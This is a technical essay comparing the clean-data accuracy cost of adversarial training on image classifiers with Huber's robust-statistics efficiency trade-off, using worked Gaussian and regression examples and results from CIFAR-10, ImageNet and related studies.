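Huber measured the loss on clean data as variance, while the accuracy lost to adversarial training is measured in misclassified images. Efron (1975) showed how to convert one into the other for two Gaussian classes. He compared two ways of finding the boundary between them. Normal discrimination estimates the centre and spread of each class and calculates the boundary from these. Logistic regression fits the boundary directly and assumes less about the data. Both reach the Bayes classifier with unlimited data, so Efron compared their excess error, which is the error beyond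 the unavoidable minimum. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as normal discrimination, so it has 1.5 to 2 times the excess error at the same large sample size.

A one-dimensional case shows how the conversion works. Suppose two equally common, normally distributed classes have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, where 15.87% of cases are misclassified. Moving the boundary slightly, to a point b, adds about 0.121b² to the error rate. The increase depends on the square of b because a small move to either side corrects nearly as many mistakes as it creates.

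If a classifier puts the boundary halfway between two estimated centres, using n/2 observations for each, the boundary has variance V/n, where V is the asymptotic variance of the estimator used for the centres. The average excess error is then about 0.121V/n. With 100 observations, this is 0.121 percentage points for the mean, 0.127 for clipping at 1.398 and 0.190 for the median. The excess error is proportional to V, so greater efficiency in Huber's sense reduces classification error, but only the small part that comes from having a finite sample.

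Ruiz-Velasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant Analysis*, found that misclassification rates and the power of hypothesis tests about the parameters give the same relative efficiency. The conversion is therefore not specific to Efron's setup.

The conversion assumes that the estimated boundary converges to the best one. If it converges to a point at distance b from the best one instead, the average excess error is about

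$$0.121\left(b^2+\frac{V}{n}\right).$$

The V/n part shrinks as the sample grows, and the b² part stays.

Under Huber's assumptions b is zero, but adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. Blanchet and colleagues review a theorem showing that if the size of the neighbourhood stays fixed as the sample grows, the parameters converge to those that minimise the worst-case loss under the true distribution. This limit may not minimise the ordinary loss. The estimates scatter around it at the usual 1/√n rate. The theorem covers opponents who reweight the data, but similar results hold for opponents who move it.

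Statisticians who use distributionally robust optimisation to avoid overfitting can shrink the neighbourhood as data accumulate, and the difference then disappears. In adversarial training, r describes the attacks the model must withstand, so having more training images is no reason to reduce it.

An adversarially trained model can therefore lose accuracy because its estimates have higher variance, as with Huber's estimator, or because adversarial training changes the target being estimated. Two small examples separate these effects.

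### Predicting a constant

Suppose the observations are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the model has to predict the next observation with a single number T. An opponent may then move that observation by up to r. Adversarial training minimises the average of ½(|xᵢ − T| + r)² over the sample. The derivative of this loss gives

$$\psi(t)=t+r\,\mathrm{sign}(t),$$

so the result is an M-estimator, and Huber's formulas apply to it directly.

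This ψ is the mean's ψ plus r times the median's ψ. At r = 0 the estimator is the mean, and as r grows it approaches the median. Huber's family also runs from the mean to the median as the clipping limit falls from infinity to zero, and this similarity is the closest connection between the two subjects.

The variance formula needs two averages. Since the average of |t| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, the numerator is

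$$E[\psi^2]=1+2r\sqrt{2/\pi}+r^2.$$

In the denominator, t contributes 1 and the jump of height 2r at zero contributes 2r times the Gaussian density there, so E[ψ′] = 1 + r√(2/π). At r = 1 the asymptotic variance is 3.596/1.798² = 1.112, and the efficiency is about 0.90. On clean data, adversarial training is therefore about 10% less efficient than the mean, and this loss is an increase in sampling variance of the kind Huber described.

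The next table compares the estimators. The third column gives the approximate effect of a single value at 50 in a sample of 1,000.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Effect of one value at 50 | Breakdown point | Local-shift sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 100% | 0.050 | 0 | 1 |
| Clipping at 1.398 | 95.5% | 0.002 | 50% | 1.19 |
| Adversarial training, r = 0.5 | 95.6% | 0.036 | 0 | infinite |
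| Adversarial training, r = 1 | 89.9% | 0.028 | 0 | infinite |
| Median | 63.7% | 0.001 | 50% | infinite |

Clipping at 1.398 and adversarial training at r = 0.5 have practically the same efficiency. Clipping reduces the effect of the stray value by 97%, but adversarial training reduces it by only 28%. The influence function of adversarial training keeps growing with distance, like the mean's.

The breakdown point is zero for a related reason. Setting the sum of the ψ values to zero gives

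T = mean + r × (share of observations above T − share below T).

The term in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the estimate is never more than r from the mean. If bad data drive the mean to infinity, the adversarially trained estimate also goes to infinity. For the rod measurements with the slipped decimal point, adversarial training with r = 0.2 cm gives 19.02 cm, close to the mean of 19.18 cm.

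Here, adversarial training loses efficiency without gaining the protection it aims for. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so its centre is the constant with the lowest worst-case loss for every r. The mean also converges to the centre, with less variance than the adversarially trained estimate, so it has a lower average loss on both altered and unaltered observations.

This example supports the analogy by showing that adversarial training can produce a Huber-type loss of efficiency, which shrinks as 1/n. But contrary to the analogy, the loss comes without Huber's protection, so bounded influence does not cause it. The estimator here loses precision by giving extra weight to the side on which each observation lies, rather than by discounting distant observations as a robust estimator does.

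The example also relies on symmetry. For exponentially distributed data with mean 1, the same method with r = 1 converges to 0.853, which is between the median (0.693) and the mean. Predicting this value gives a squared error about 0.022 higher than predicting the mean, and more data does not reduce the difference.

### Fitting a line to noiseless data

The other example has no sampling variance. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, y equals x exactly, and the model is a line through the origin, y = θx. Ordinary least squares finds θ = 1 from a single observation. Huber's clipped version of least squares does too, because every residual is zero at θ = 1 and there is nothing to clip. Neither method loses any accuracy on clean data at any sample size.

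In linear regression, the worst-case error under adversarial training has a simple formula, which is the starting point of *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023). If an opponent may change x by up to r, the prediction θx can change by up to r|θ|. The opponent chooses the direction that increases the error, so the worst-case squared error at one data point is (|y − θx| + r|θ|)².

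With y = x and θ between 0 and 1, the average of this over the Gaussian distribution is

$$(1-\theta)^2+2r\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\theta(1-\theta)+r^2\theta^2.$$

At θ = 1 the model fits perfectly and its worst-case error is r². Lowering the slope by a small amount u makes the model less sensitive to the opponent, which reduces the last term by about 2r²u. It also creates ordinary errors, which raise the middle term by about 2r√(2/π)u. The reduction is larger only if r exceeds √(2/π), or about 0.80. Up to that radius, adversarial training leaves the slope at 1. Beyond it, the best slope is

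$$\theta=\frac{1-r\sqrt{2/\pi}}{1-2r\sqrt{2/\pi}+r^2},$$

until it reaches zero at r = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. That endpoint agrees with Ribeiro and colleagues' general condition for when adversarial training sets all coefficients to zero.

| Radius r | Slope | Excess squared error on clean data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| up to 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.754 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.269 | 0.53 |
| 1.25 or more | 0 | 1 |

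At r = 1, the model predicts half the correct value for every input. Its squared error on clean data is 0.25, compared with 0 for an ordinary model, but its worst-case error is 0.90 instead of 1.

At r = 1, the fitted slope varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.17 in samples of 100 and about 0.017 in samples of 10,000. As the sample grows, the slope therefore converges to 0.5 and the excess error settles at 0.25. If sampling variance explained the loss, the excess error would fall to zero.

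In this example, adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data in a way that has no counterpart in Huber's theorem. The slope that minimises the adversarial loss is less accurate on clean data. Ribeiro and colleagues' results suggest that this is typical of linear regression, where adversarial training works much like methods that shrink the coefficients. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with a limit on the change to each variable, its solutions were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. These methods reduce the model's dependence on its inputs, whereas Huber's method reduces the weight of unusual observations.

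The example assumes that the correct answer y stays the same when the opponent changes x, although the true relationship would give a different y for the new x. This strong assumption makes the perfect line vulnerable. It is more natural for photographs, because a change too small to notice should not change the correct label from cat to truck.

In the flat stretch up to 0.80, where the radius is small, the fitted line still passes through every training point. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) describes adversarial training as preventing an exact fit to the training data, but only in the sense that the worst-case loss cannot reach zero at any positive radius. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the same happens in models with more parameters than observations. Up to a radius that one can calculate from the data, a solution that fits every training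 point exactly also minimises the worst-case loss.

When the data contain noise that the model cannot fit, the slope starts to fall at once. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020) analysed small radii in general in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*. They defined the "adversarial cost" as the increase in expected loss on clean data when the robust optimum replaces the ordinary one. For smooth losses, this cost is about half the squared parameter shift, weighted by the curvature of the loss. The shift is normally proportional to r, so the cost grows as r².

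Their result requires that small input changes affect the loss at the ordinary optimum, which is not true of a perfect fit. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to y satisfies this condition. With unlimited data, the slope is then 0.957 at r = 0.1 and 0.909 at r = 0.2. The excess squared errors are 0.0019 and 0.0084, so doubling the radius increases the excess error a little more than fourfold.

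## Does the cost have the right size and shrink with more data?

For Huber's trade-off to explain the accuracy cost, adversarial training would have to act like an inefficient estimator, one that converges to the best classifier but needs more data to get there. A classifier's estimation error is the part of its error rate that comes from having a finite training sample. In the two-class example based on Efron's work, this part is proportional to V/n, so a method with efficiency e has 1/e times the estimation error of a fully efficient one. The accuracy cost would then be

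$$\text{cost}=\left(\frac{1}{e}-1\right)\times\text{estimation error of the ordinary model}.$$

The loss in accuracy should therefore be modest where the ordinary model makes few mistakes, and it should fall in proportion to 1/n as the training set size n grows.

### A rough size check

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 labels 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its estimation error is at most 4 points. Clipping at 1.398 would raise that error by 4.7%, or at most 0.2 points, and using the median would add at most 2.3 points. In exact matches, adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lowers accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, which would raise the error from 4.0 to 11.9 points. For Huber's trade-off to explain that increase, the efficiency would have to be 4.0/11.9, or about 0.34. The adversarially trained network would then learn as much from 50,000 images as an efficient method learns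 from about 17,000.

The next table repeats the calculation for other benchmarks. The measured costs for CIFAR are Bunzel's averages over exact matches, and the ImageNet figure is for the most accurate of the three robust ResNet-50 networks. The last column treats all of the ordinary model's error as estimation error, so the true efficiency would have to be even lower than the values shown.

| Benchmark | Ordinary error | Cost at a 4.7% premium | Measured cost | Efficiency needed |
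|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 19.3 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 23.5 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 0.65 |

The efficiency loss Huber recommended accepting is far too small to explain the accuracy loss in any row of the table. The efficiency loss of an estimator as inefficient as the median, which has an efficiency of 0.64, could just about explain the accuracy loss on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

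The V/n formula in Huber's theory describes models with few parameters and large samples, but the check applies it to networks with millions of parameters and only 50,000 training images. The error of these networks may fall more slowly than 1/n. If it fell as 1/√n, an efficiency of e would multiply the error by 1/√e rather than 1/e, and the first row would require an efficiency of 0.11.

The median's efficiency of 0.64 also applies to estimating one number, and a robust method might be less efficient than that when it estimates millions of parameters. Lower efficiency would make Huber's account easier to defend.

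The assumption that all 4 points are estimation error is more plausible than it sounds. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so very little of the error seems to be unavoidable.

The size of the accuracy loss is therefore evidence against the ordinary efficiency loss in Huber's trade-off as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a larger efficiency loss with some other cause. Any such loss would still have to shrink as the training set grows.

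### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary and robust networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. With few training images, the robust networks were sometimes more accurate than the ordinary ones, especially on MNIST. With larger training sets, the robust networks were less accurate. An efficiency loss would instead reduce accuracy most when the training set is small.

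In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a small network, WideResNet-40-2, on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, at ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The accuracy gap between ordinary and robust networks narrowed as the number of images increased, and they concluded by extrapolation that it should close with enough data.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Raghunathan and colleagues also report that with about 100 training images the robust network can be slightly more accurate than the standard one, although they left training sets that small out of their curves. Both sets of results fit a cost that starts at or below zero, rises to a peak, and then falls. If the cost does follow this pattern, Tsipras and colleagues emphasised the rise and Raghunathan and colleagues emphasised the fall.

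The two groups also agree on the size of the cost where their settings overlap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for the full CIFAR-10 training set at two small radii. The table shows the cost in percentage points.

| ℓ∞ radius | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | – | 0.5 |
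| 2/255 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 4/255 | 5.7 | – |
| 8/255 | 12.6 | – |

Raghunathan and colleagues gave unaltered and perturbed images equal weight in training. Tsipras and colleagues did something similar by filling half of each training batch with unaltered images. Their accuracy loss then fell to 2.1 points at 2/255 but was still 7.5 points at 8/255, so leaving unaltered images out of training doesn't fully explain the loss.

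The disagreement about MNIST seems to have a technical cause. At a radius of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37% on the full training set. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found no drop at the same radius. Their robust network was more accurate than the ordinary one in small samples, and with more data both reached the same small error. They attribute the earlier result to adversarial training that had not converged, and report that it did converge when they used a different rule for choosing the random starting weights. Ordinary training worked equally well with either rule. Some reported drops in accuracy may therefore come from incomplete training, which neither Huber's theory nor a conflict between accuracy and robustness would explain.

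Raghunathan and colleagues also support the extrapolation to zero on CIFAR-10 by observing that networks can reach 100% accuracy on the training images with either ordinary or adversarial training, and that the robust network does so even when an attacker perturbs the images. The networks are evidently flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on these images, so the loss must arise when they generalise to new ones. But large networks can also fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, so a perfect fit to 50,000 images doesn't establish that the same kind of network would be both robust and fully accurate on an unlimited supply.

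The extrapolation also starts from radii no larger than half the usual 8/255. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and reports that the accuracy gap stayed the same or widened when random training images were removed. This fits a cost that shrinks with more data, but not one that reliably halves when the data double.

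By contrast, the gap shrank as Dong and colleagues removed more of the hardest images. They scored each image by how often the network classified its perturbed version correctly during adversarial training, and the images with the lowest scores tend to look ambiguous. With only the best-scoring 10% of images left, ordinary and adversarial training gave about the same standard accuracy.

The accuracy gap narrows partly because the ordinary network gets worse, since ordinary training learns a lot from hard images. Still, training sets of equal size produced very different gaps. Sample size and a single fixed efficiency can't explain the difference, but selecting images also changes the distribution, which can change an estimator's efficiency.

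### How correct data can increase the error

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for a cost that shrinks with more data, without relying on outliers or noise. They treat adversarial training as adding extra, correctly labeled inputs to the training set. A model with more parameters than training points can fit the data exactly in many ways, so the result depends on which fit the training method finds. In their analysis, it finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

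To put numbers on their three-dimensional example, suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + x₃ and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), where y = 1. The smallest coefficients that fit this point are (0, 0, 1). They miss the effect of x₁ but are otherwise right.

Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, y = 2, requires the first two coefficients to add up to 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares splits this total equally, giving (1, 1, 1). This moves the first coefficient closer to its true value but moves the second away from 0, which was correct. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 4 to 11.

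A further training point, (0, 1, 0) with y = 0, removes the problem. The three points determine all the coefficients, and the error falls to zero. Without the added point (1, 1, 0), the fit would still miss the effect of x₁ and the error would still be 4, so the correct observation that increased the error in the smaller sample reduces it in the larger one.

The harm generally depends on a mismatch between what the training method minimises and what determines prediction error. The minimum-norm rule weights all coefficients equally, but an error in the coefficient of a highly variable input increases prediction error more. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra points with correct labels never increase the error when all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

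Their 2019 paper gives an example with actual perturbations. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase and a small shift in the input doesn't change the output. From 40 samples, ordinary training learns a straight line, which is nearly right at the whole numbers. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around every sample, and the resulting curve is far from the staircase where samples are missing. From 25,000 samples, adversarial training learns the staircase and becomes more accurate than ordinary training. The training problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and the loss of accuracy in small samples comes from the lack of data.

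In these examples the cost falls with n, as Huber's account predicts, but for a different reason. Huber's estimator loses precision because it uses only part of the information in good observations. The minimum-norm model is given more correct information and still becomes less accurate, because its predictions are poor where the data still don't determine them. So even a cost that shrank to zero would be consistent with Huber's explanation but would not confirm it.

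### What robust self-training recovers

If missing information causes the drop in accuracy, unlabelled images should reduce it, because they show which inputs vary most. In robust self-training, an ordinary network learns from the labelled images and then labels the unlabelled ones. A second network then trains adversarially on both sets.

In the three-dimensional example, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, we would know that x₂ has ten times the variance of x₁. Robust self-training would then set the first two coefficients to 1.82 and 0.18 instead of 1 and 1, and the squared error would be 0.36, compared with 4 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model that supplied the labels.

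Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection to Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% at radius 8/255. Ordinary training reaches 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the cost of adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both methods used the same data. The 4.5-point gain overstates how much the cost shrank, because the extra images also improve ordinary training.

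At smaller radii, the self-trained networks had higher standard accuracy (95.58% at 1/255 and 95.15% at 2/255) than an ordinary network trained without the extra unlabelled images (94.63%). Here too, the fairer comparison would be an ordinary network that also used those images, which would probably have scored above 94.63%.

The 8/255 experiment enlarged the training set to 11 times its original size. A cost proportional to 1/n would have fallen from 7.9 points to 0.7, but 4.6 points remained. This is only a loose test, because the ordinary network mislabels some of the added images, and because those images were selected from Tiny Images differently from the labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the cost completely.

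### When more data widens the gap

The cost can also grow with the training set, as Tsipras and colleagues found, and in some simple models one can calculate when. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes with centres at −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ. In one dimension, the classifier multiplies the input by a single weight between −1 and 1. The loss is linear, so it rewards confident correct answers instead of counting mistakes.

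Ordinary training estimates the positive class's centre from the sample and sets the weight to +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the estimate. Adversarial training does the same only if the estimated centre is more than r from zero. If it is closer, any non-zero weight has a higher worst-case loss than a weight of 0, so the classifier ignores the input.

The true centre is at μ, so if r is smaller than μ, the estimate eventually settles above r. Adversarial training then finds the right weight, and the gap in standard loss closes. If r is larger than μ, the estimate settles below r, and the gap grows with each increase in sample size towards a positive limit.

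The table shows the gap for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as a percentage of the limit it approaches when r is larger than μ.

| Training points | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 4 | 6% | 38% |
| 16 | 11% | 80% |
| 64 | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

The gap rises and then falls when r = 0.5, which is the shape that would reconcile the CIFAR-10 results, but it never falls when r = 1.5.

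The rising stretch can be very long. Chen and colleagues proved that when r is smaller than μ, the gap grows at least until n reaches

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-r/\mu}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

If σ is 100 times μ and r is 0.95μ, this is about 60,000 observations, more than the CIFAR-10 training set contains. So a gap that grows over all the available data may still close with more data.

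The case of large r may be relevant to image perturbations that people hardly notice, although Raghunathan and colleagues interpret it as one in which the perturbation is big enough to change the correct answer. When the input has many coordinates, Chen and colleagues' condition applies to each of them separately. The average difference between cats and trucks in a single pixel may well be smaller than 2r, even if changing every pixel by r leaves the cat recognisable. In their model, adversarial training then makes no use of that pixel, however many training images are used.

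*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) examines the robust model's own standard loss instead of its gap to an ordinary model. As the training set grows, this loss falls steadily for small r, and falls, rises and falls again for r somewhat below μ. For r at or above μ, the loss rises once the training set passes a certain size.

More data can make a model worse because they make the estimate of the centre more accurate, and an accurate estimate leads adversarial training to ignore the input. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and r = 1.5, the estimate exceeds 1.5 by chance in 31% of samples of 4, and adversarial training then learns the right weight. This happens in 16% of samples of 16 and 2% of samples of 64.

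Min and colleagues also proved that more data can hurt without the linear loss: in a two-dimensional problem where the loss counts mistakes, it always hurts when the perturbation is large. Huber's estimator doesn't behave like this on clean data.

Linear regression shows the contrast with Huber most clearly. Chen and colleagues simulated it with one Gaussian input, noisy outputs and 1 to 20 observations. The gap was strongly negative at first, because least squares is extremely unstable with only one or two observations, while adversarial training limits the slope. It then grew with the sample size, even at a radius of 0.05.

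In the regression result, adversarial training reduces variance but adds bias, so it helps in small samples and hurts in large ones. Huber's estimator adds variance but no bias when errors are symmetric, so any loss on clean data is greatest in small samples and shrinks as the sample grows. Tsipras and colleagues' curves resemble the regression result, though incomplete training may have contributed to this on MNIST.

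### Generated images

Image generators allow training on far more than 50,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues ran the largest such experiments on CIFAR-10, and their best network trained on 500 million samples. About seven in eight of these were generated images, and the rest were repeated CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares this network's standard accuracy with earlier results at radius 8/255. In the second row, the shortfall is relative to the ordinary network that used the same unlabelled images, and in the last two rows it is relative to an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 96.0% accuracy.

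| Training data | Standard accuracy | Shortfall in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50,000 photographs | 87.3% | 7.9 |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs added | 91.8% | 4.6 |
| Millions of generated images added (2023 recipe) | 92.44% | 3.6 |
| 500 million samples, mostly generated | 93.68% | 2.3 |

The cost is clearly smaller with more data, although the last network is also much larger than the others. But 500 million images is 10,000 times the size of the original training set, so a cost proportional to 1/n would have fallen below a thousandth of a point. The measured cost is still 2.3 points, and sampling error on a test of 10,000 images is much too small to explain it. An ordinary version of the same large network, trained on the same images, might well score above 96.0%, which would make the true cost greater.

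The best defence of the 1/n prediction is that generated images are poor substitutes for photographs. The generators learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so half a billion of their products contain much less new information than half a billion independent photographs would. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the quality of the generated images matters a great deal. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from generators of different quality, and fitted the test loss with the formula

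$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. (This β is a fitted exponent, not the weight in TRADES.) Better generators lowered E, but even for a hypothetical perfect generator, two versions of the fit put it at 0.48 and 0.52.

They predict from these fits that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They attribute this limit to attacked images that people also misclassify. The loss L combines performance on unaltered and perturbed images, so the fits don't give a separate limit for standard accuracy. An ordinary model's loss would also level off above zero if some images were ambiguous.

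Much larger collections of real photographs exist, but researchers have mostly used them for ordinary training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on average with ten times as much data, and about 13 points less often with ten times as many parameters. The attacks included geometric masks, colour changes and artistic renderings, with no fixed limit r on the size of the change. The accuracy cost can't be calculated from this comparison because it has no matched pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

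On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy at radius 8/255 is still rising slowly with more data but remains below the level that ordinary training reaches. Part of the shortfall may come from the training objective. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with a weight of 5 on stability, and a smaller weight would normally raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, this weight would matter only if the most accurate classifier were not also the most stable.

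## Does a cost remain when the distribution is known?

Huber's trade-off causes no loss of accuracy with unlimited clean data, so if an adversarially trained classifier is still less accurate than an ordinary one even then, the loss has another source. Whether there is such a loss depends on whether the classifier with the lowest error on unaltered inputs also has the lowest error under attack, which is true for some distributions and provably false for others.

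### A distribution with an unavoidable cost

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

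An attacker who can change every feature by up to r = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on this average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

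Combining the features more cleverly does not help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. In unaltered data, the weak features follow the distribution of the true class. The limit arises because the attack gives them exactly the distribution of the other class, while the first feature still matches the true class 95% of the time.

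| | Unaltered data | Attacked data |
|---|---:|---:|
| First feature agrees with g | 95% | 5% |
| First feature disagrees with g | 5% | 95% |
| Right answer | g | the opposite of g |

Suppose a classifier answers against g in a share a of the agreeing cases and a share b of the disagreeing cases. These shares are the same for unaltered and attacked data, because inputs in the same row of the table have the same distribution. The classifier's error on unaltered data and its accuracy on attacked data are then

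$$\text{standard error}=0.95a+0.05b,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=0.05a+0.95b.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 19 gives 18.05a + 0.95b, which is at least 0.05a + 0.95b. So the accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the standard error.

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The Bayes classifier, which combines all the features, has 99.95% standard accuracy, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%. The highest attainable robust accuracy is 95%, and a classifier that reaches it also has 95% standard accuracy, about 5 points below the Bayes classifier's.

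No amount of data reduces this cost, because the proof involves no training sample and covers every possible rule, including the Bayes classifier. More data would describe the two classes more precisely, but an attacked input of one class would still match an unaltered input of the other in 10,000 of its 10,001 features. Huber's lower bound on bias also relies on two situations that look alike, but the unavoidable error there arises when the data are contaminated, and the median still converges to the true centre when they are clean.

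Adversarial training finds the robust solution in this example. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on the full distribution with a standard loss is over 99% accurate but less than 1% accurate under attack. With the adversarial loss, the classifier gives no weight to the weak features, because the attack makes each of them point to the wrong class on average. The 5-point drop in accuracy comes entirely from the cases in which the stable feature is wrong, so there would be no drop if that feature were always right.

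### Gaussian classes with and without a cost

The weak features in this model are deliberately fragile, but a cost can also arise in more ordinary settings. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with centres at −μ and +μ and variance 1 in every direction. The attacker can move an input up to an ℓ2 distance r, where r is less than the length of μ. The best classifier under attack is the one that would be best without an attack if each centre were moved a distance r towards the other.

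If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the centres in both cases. The Bayes classifier is then also the most robust one, so choosing the most robust classifier doesn't reduce accuracy.

If one class is rarer, the best boundary is closer to the rare class's centre, and it moves further in that direction when the classifier must withstand an attack. Suppose the centres are −1 and +1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data, and r is 0.5. The Bayes classifier puts the boundary at 0.69, and the best robust classifier puts it at 1.39. The error under attack falls from 20.8% to 18.6%, while the error on unaltered inputs rises from 11.2% to 13.7%. Most of the added errors on unaltered inputs are in the rare class, where the robust classifier recognises 35% of members, compared with 62% for the Bayes classifier.

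This 2.5-point cost remains regardless of the training method, the amount of data or the model's flexibility. But it can't explain the results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because those datasets have the same number of images in every class.

Equal class sizes do not guarantee a zero cost, though. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best robust classifier for two equally common Gaussian classes with any covariance matrix Σ. The Bayes classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. The robust classifier uses

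$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|_2=r.$$

This is equivalent to assuming extra noise of variance τ in every feature, which reduces the weight of features that vary little.

Suppose one feature has class centres at ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has class centres at ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The first feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy and the second 97.7%, but a change of 0.3 can move the second from one centre past the midpoint. The Bayes classifier uses both features and is right on 98.7% of unaltered inputs but only 32.6% of attacked ones at r = 0.3. The best robust classifier is right on 78.0% of attacked inputs and 87.8% of unaltered ones, 10.9 points below the Bayes classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

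A third class can also create a cost. Dobriban and colleagues found that with three Gaussian classes in a row, the best robust classifier can abruptly stop predicting the middle class as the attack radius grows. For equally common classes centred at −2, 0 and 2 with standard deviation 1, the Bayes classifier places its boundaries at −1 and +1 and has an error of 21.2%. Up to a radius of about 0.41, the same boundaries give the lowest error under attack, so there is no cost. Beyond that radius, the attacker can push so many inputs out of the narrow middle region that the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class and separates the other two at 0. The error on unaltered inputs then jumps to 34.9%, a cost of 13.7 points.

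### When every accurate classifier has a crowded boundary

These examples all assume particular distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a more general bound. Consider an input that lies within r of the classifier's own boundary. If the classifier labels it correctly, an attacker can push it across the boundary and cause an error. If the classifier labels it incorrectly, there is an error even without an attack. Each such input therefore causes a standard error, a robust error or both, and so

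$$\text{standard error}+\text{robust error}\ \ge\ P(\text{input lies within } r \text{ of the boundary}).$$

In Tsipras and colleagues' model with the numbers above, 99.87% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the boundary of the classifier that uses the average. This classifier misclassifies 0.13% of unperturbed inputs. Subtracting that from 99.87% gives a lower bound of 99.74% on its robust error. Its actual robust error is 99.87%.

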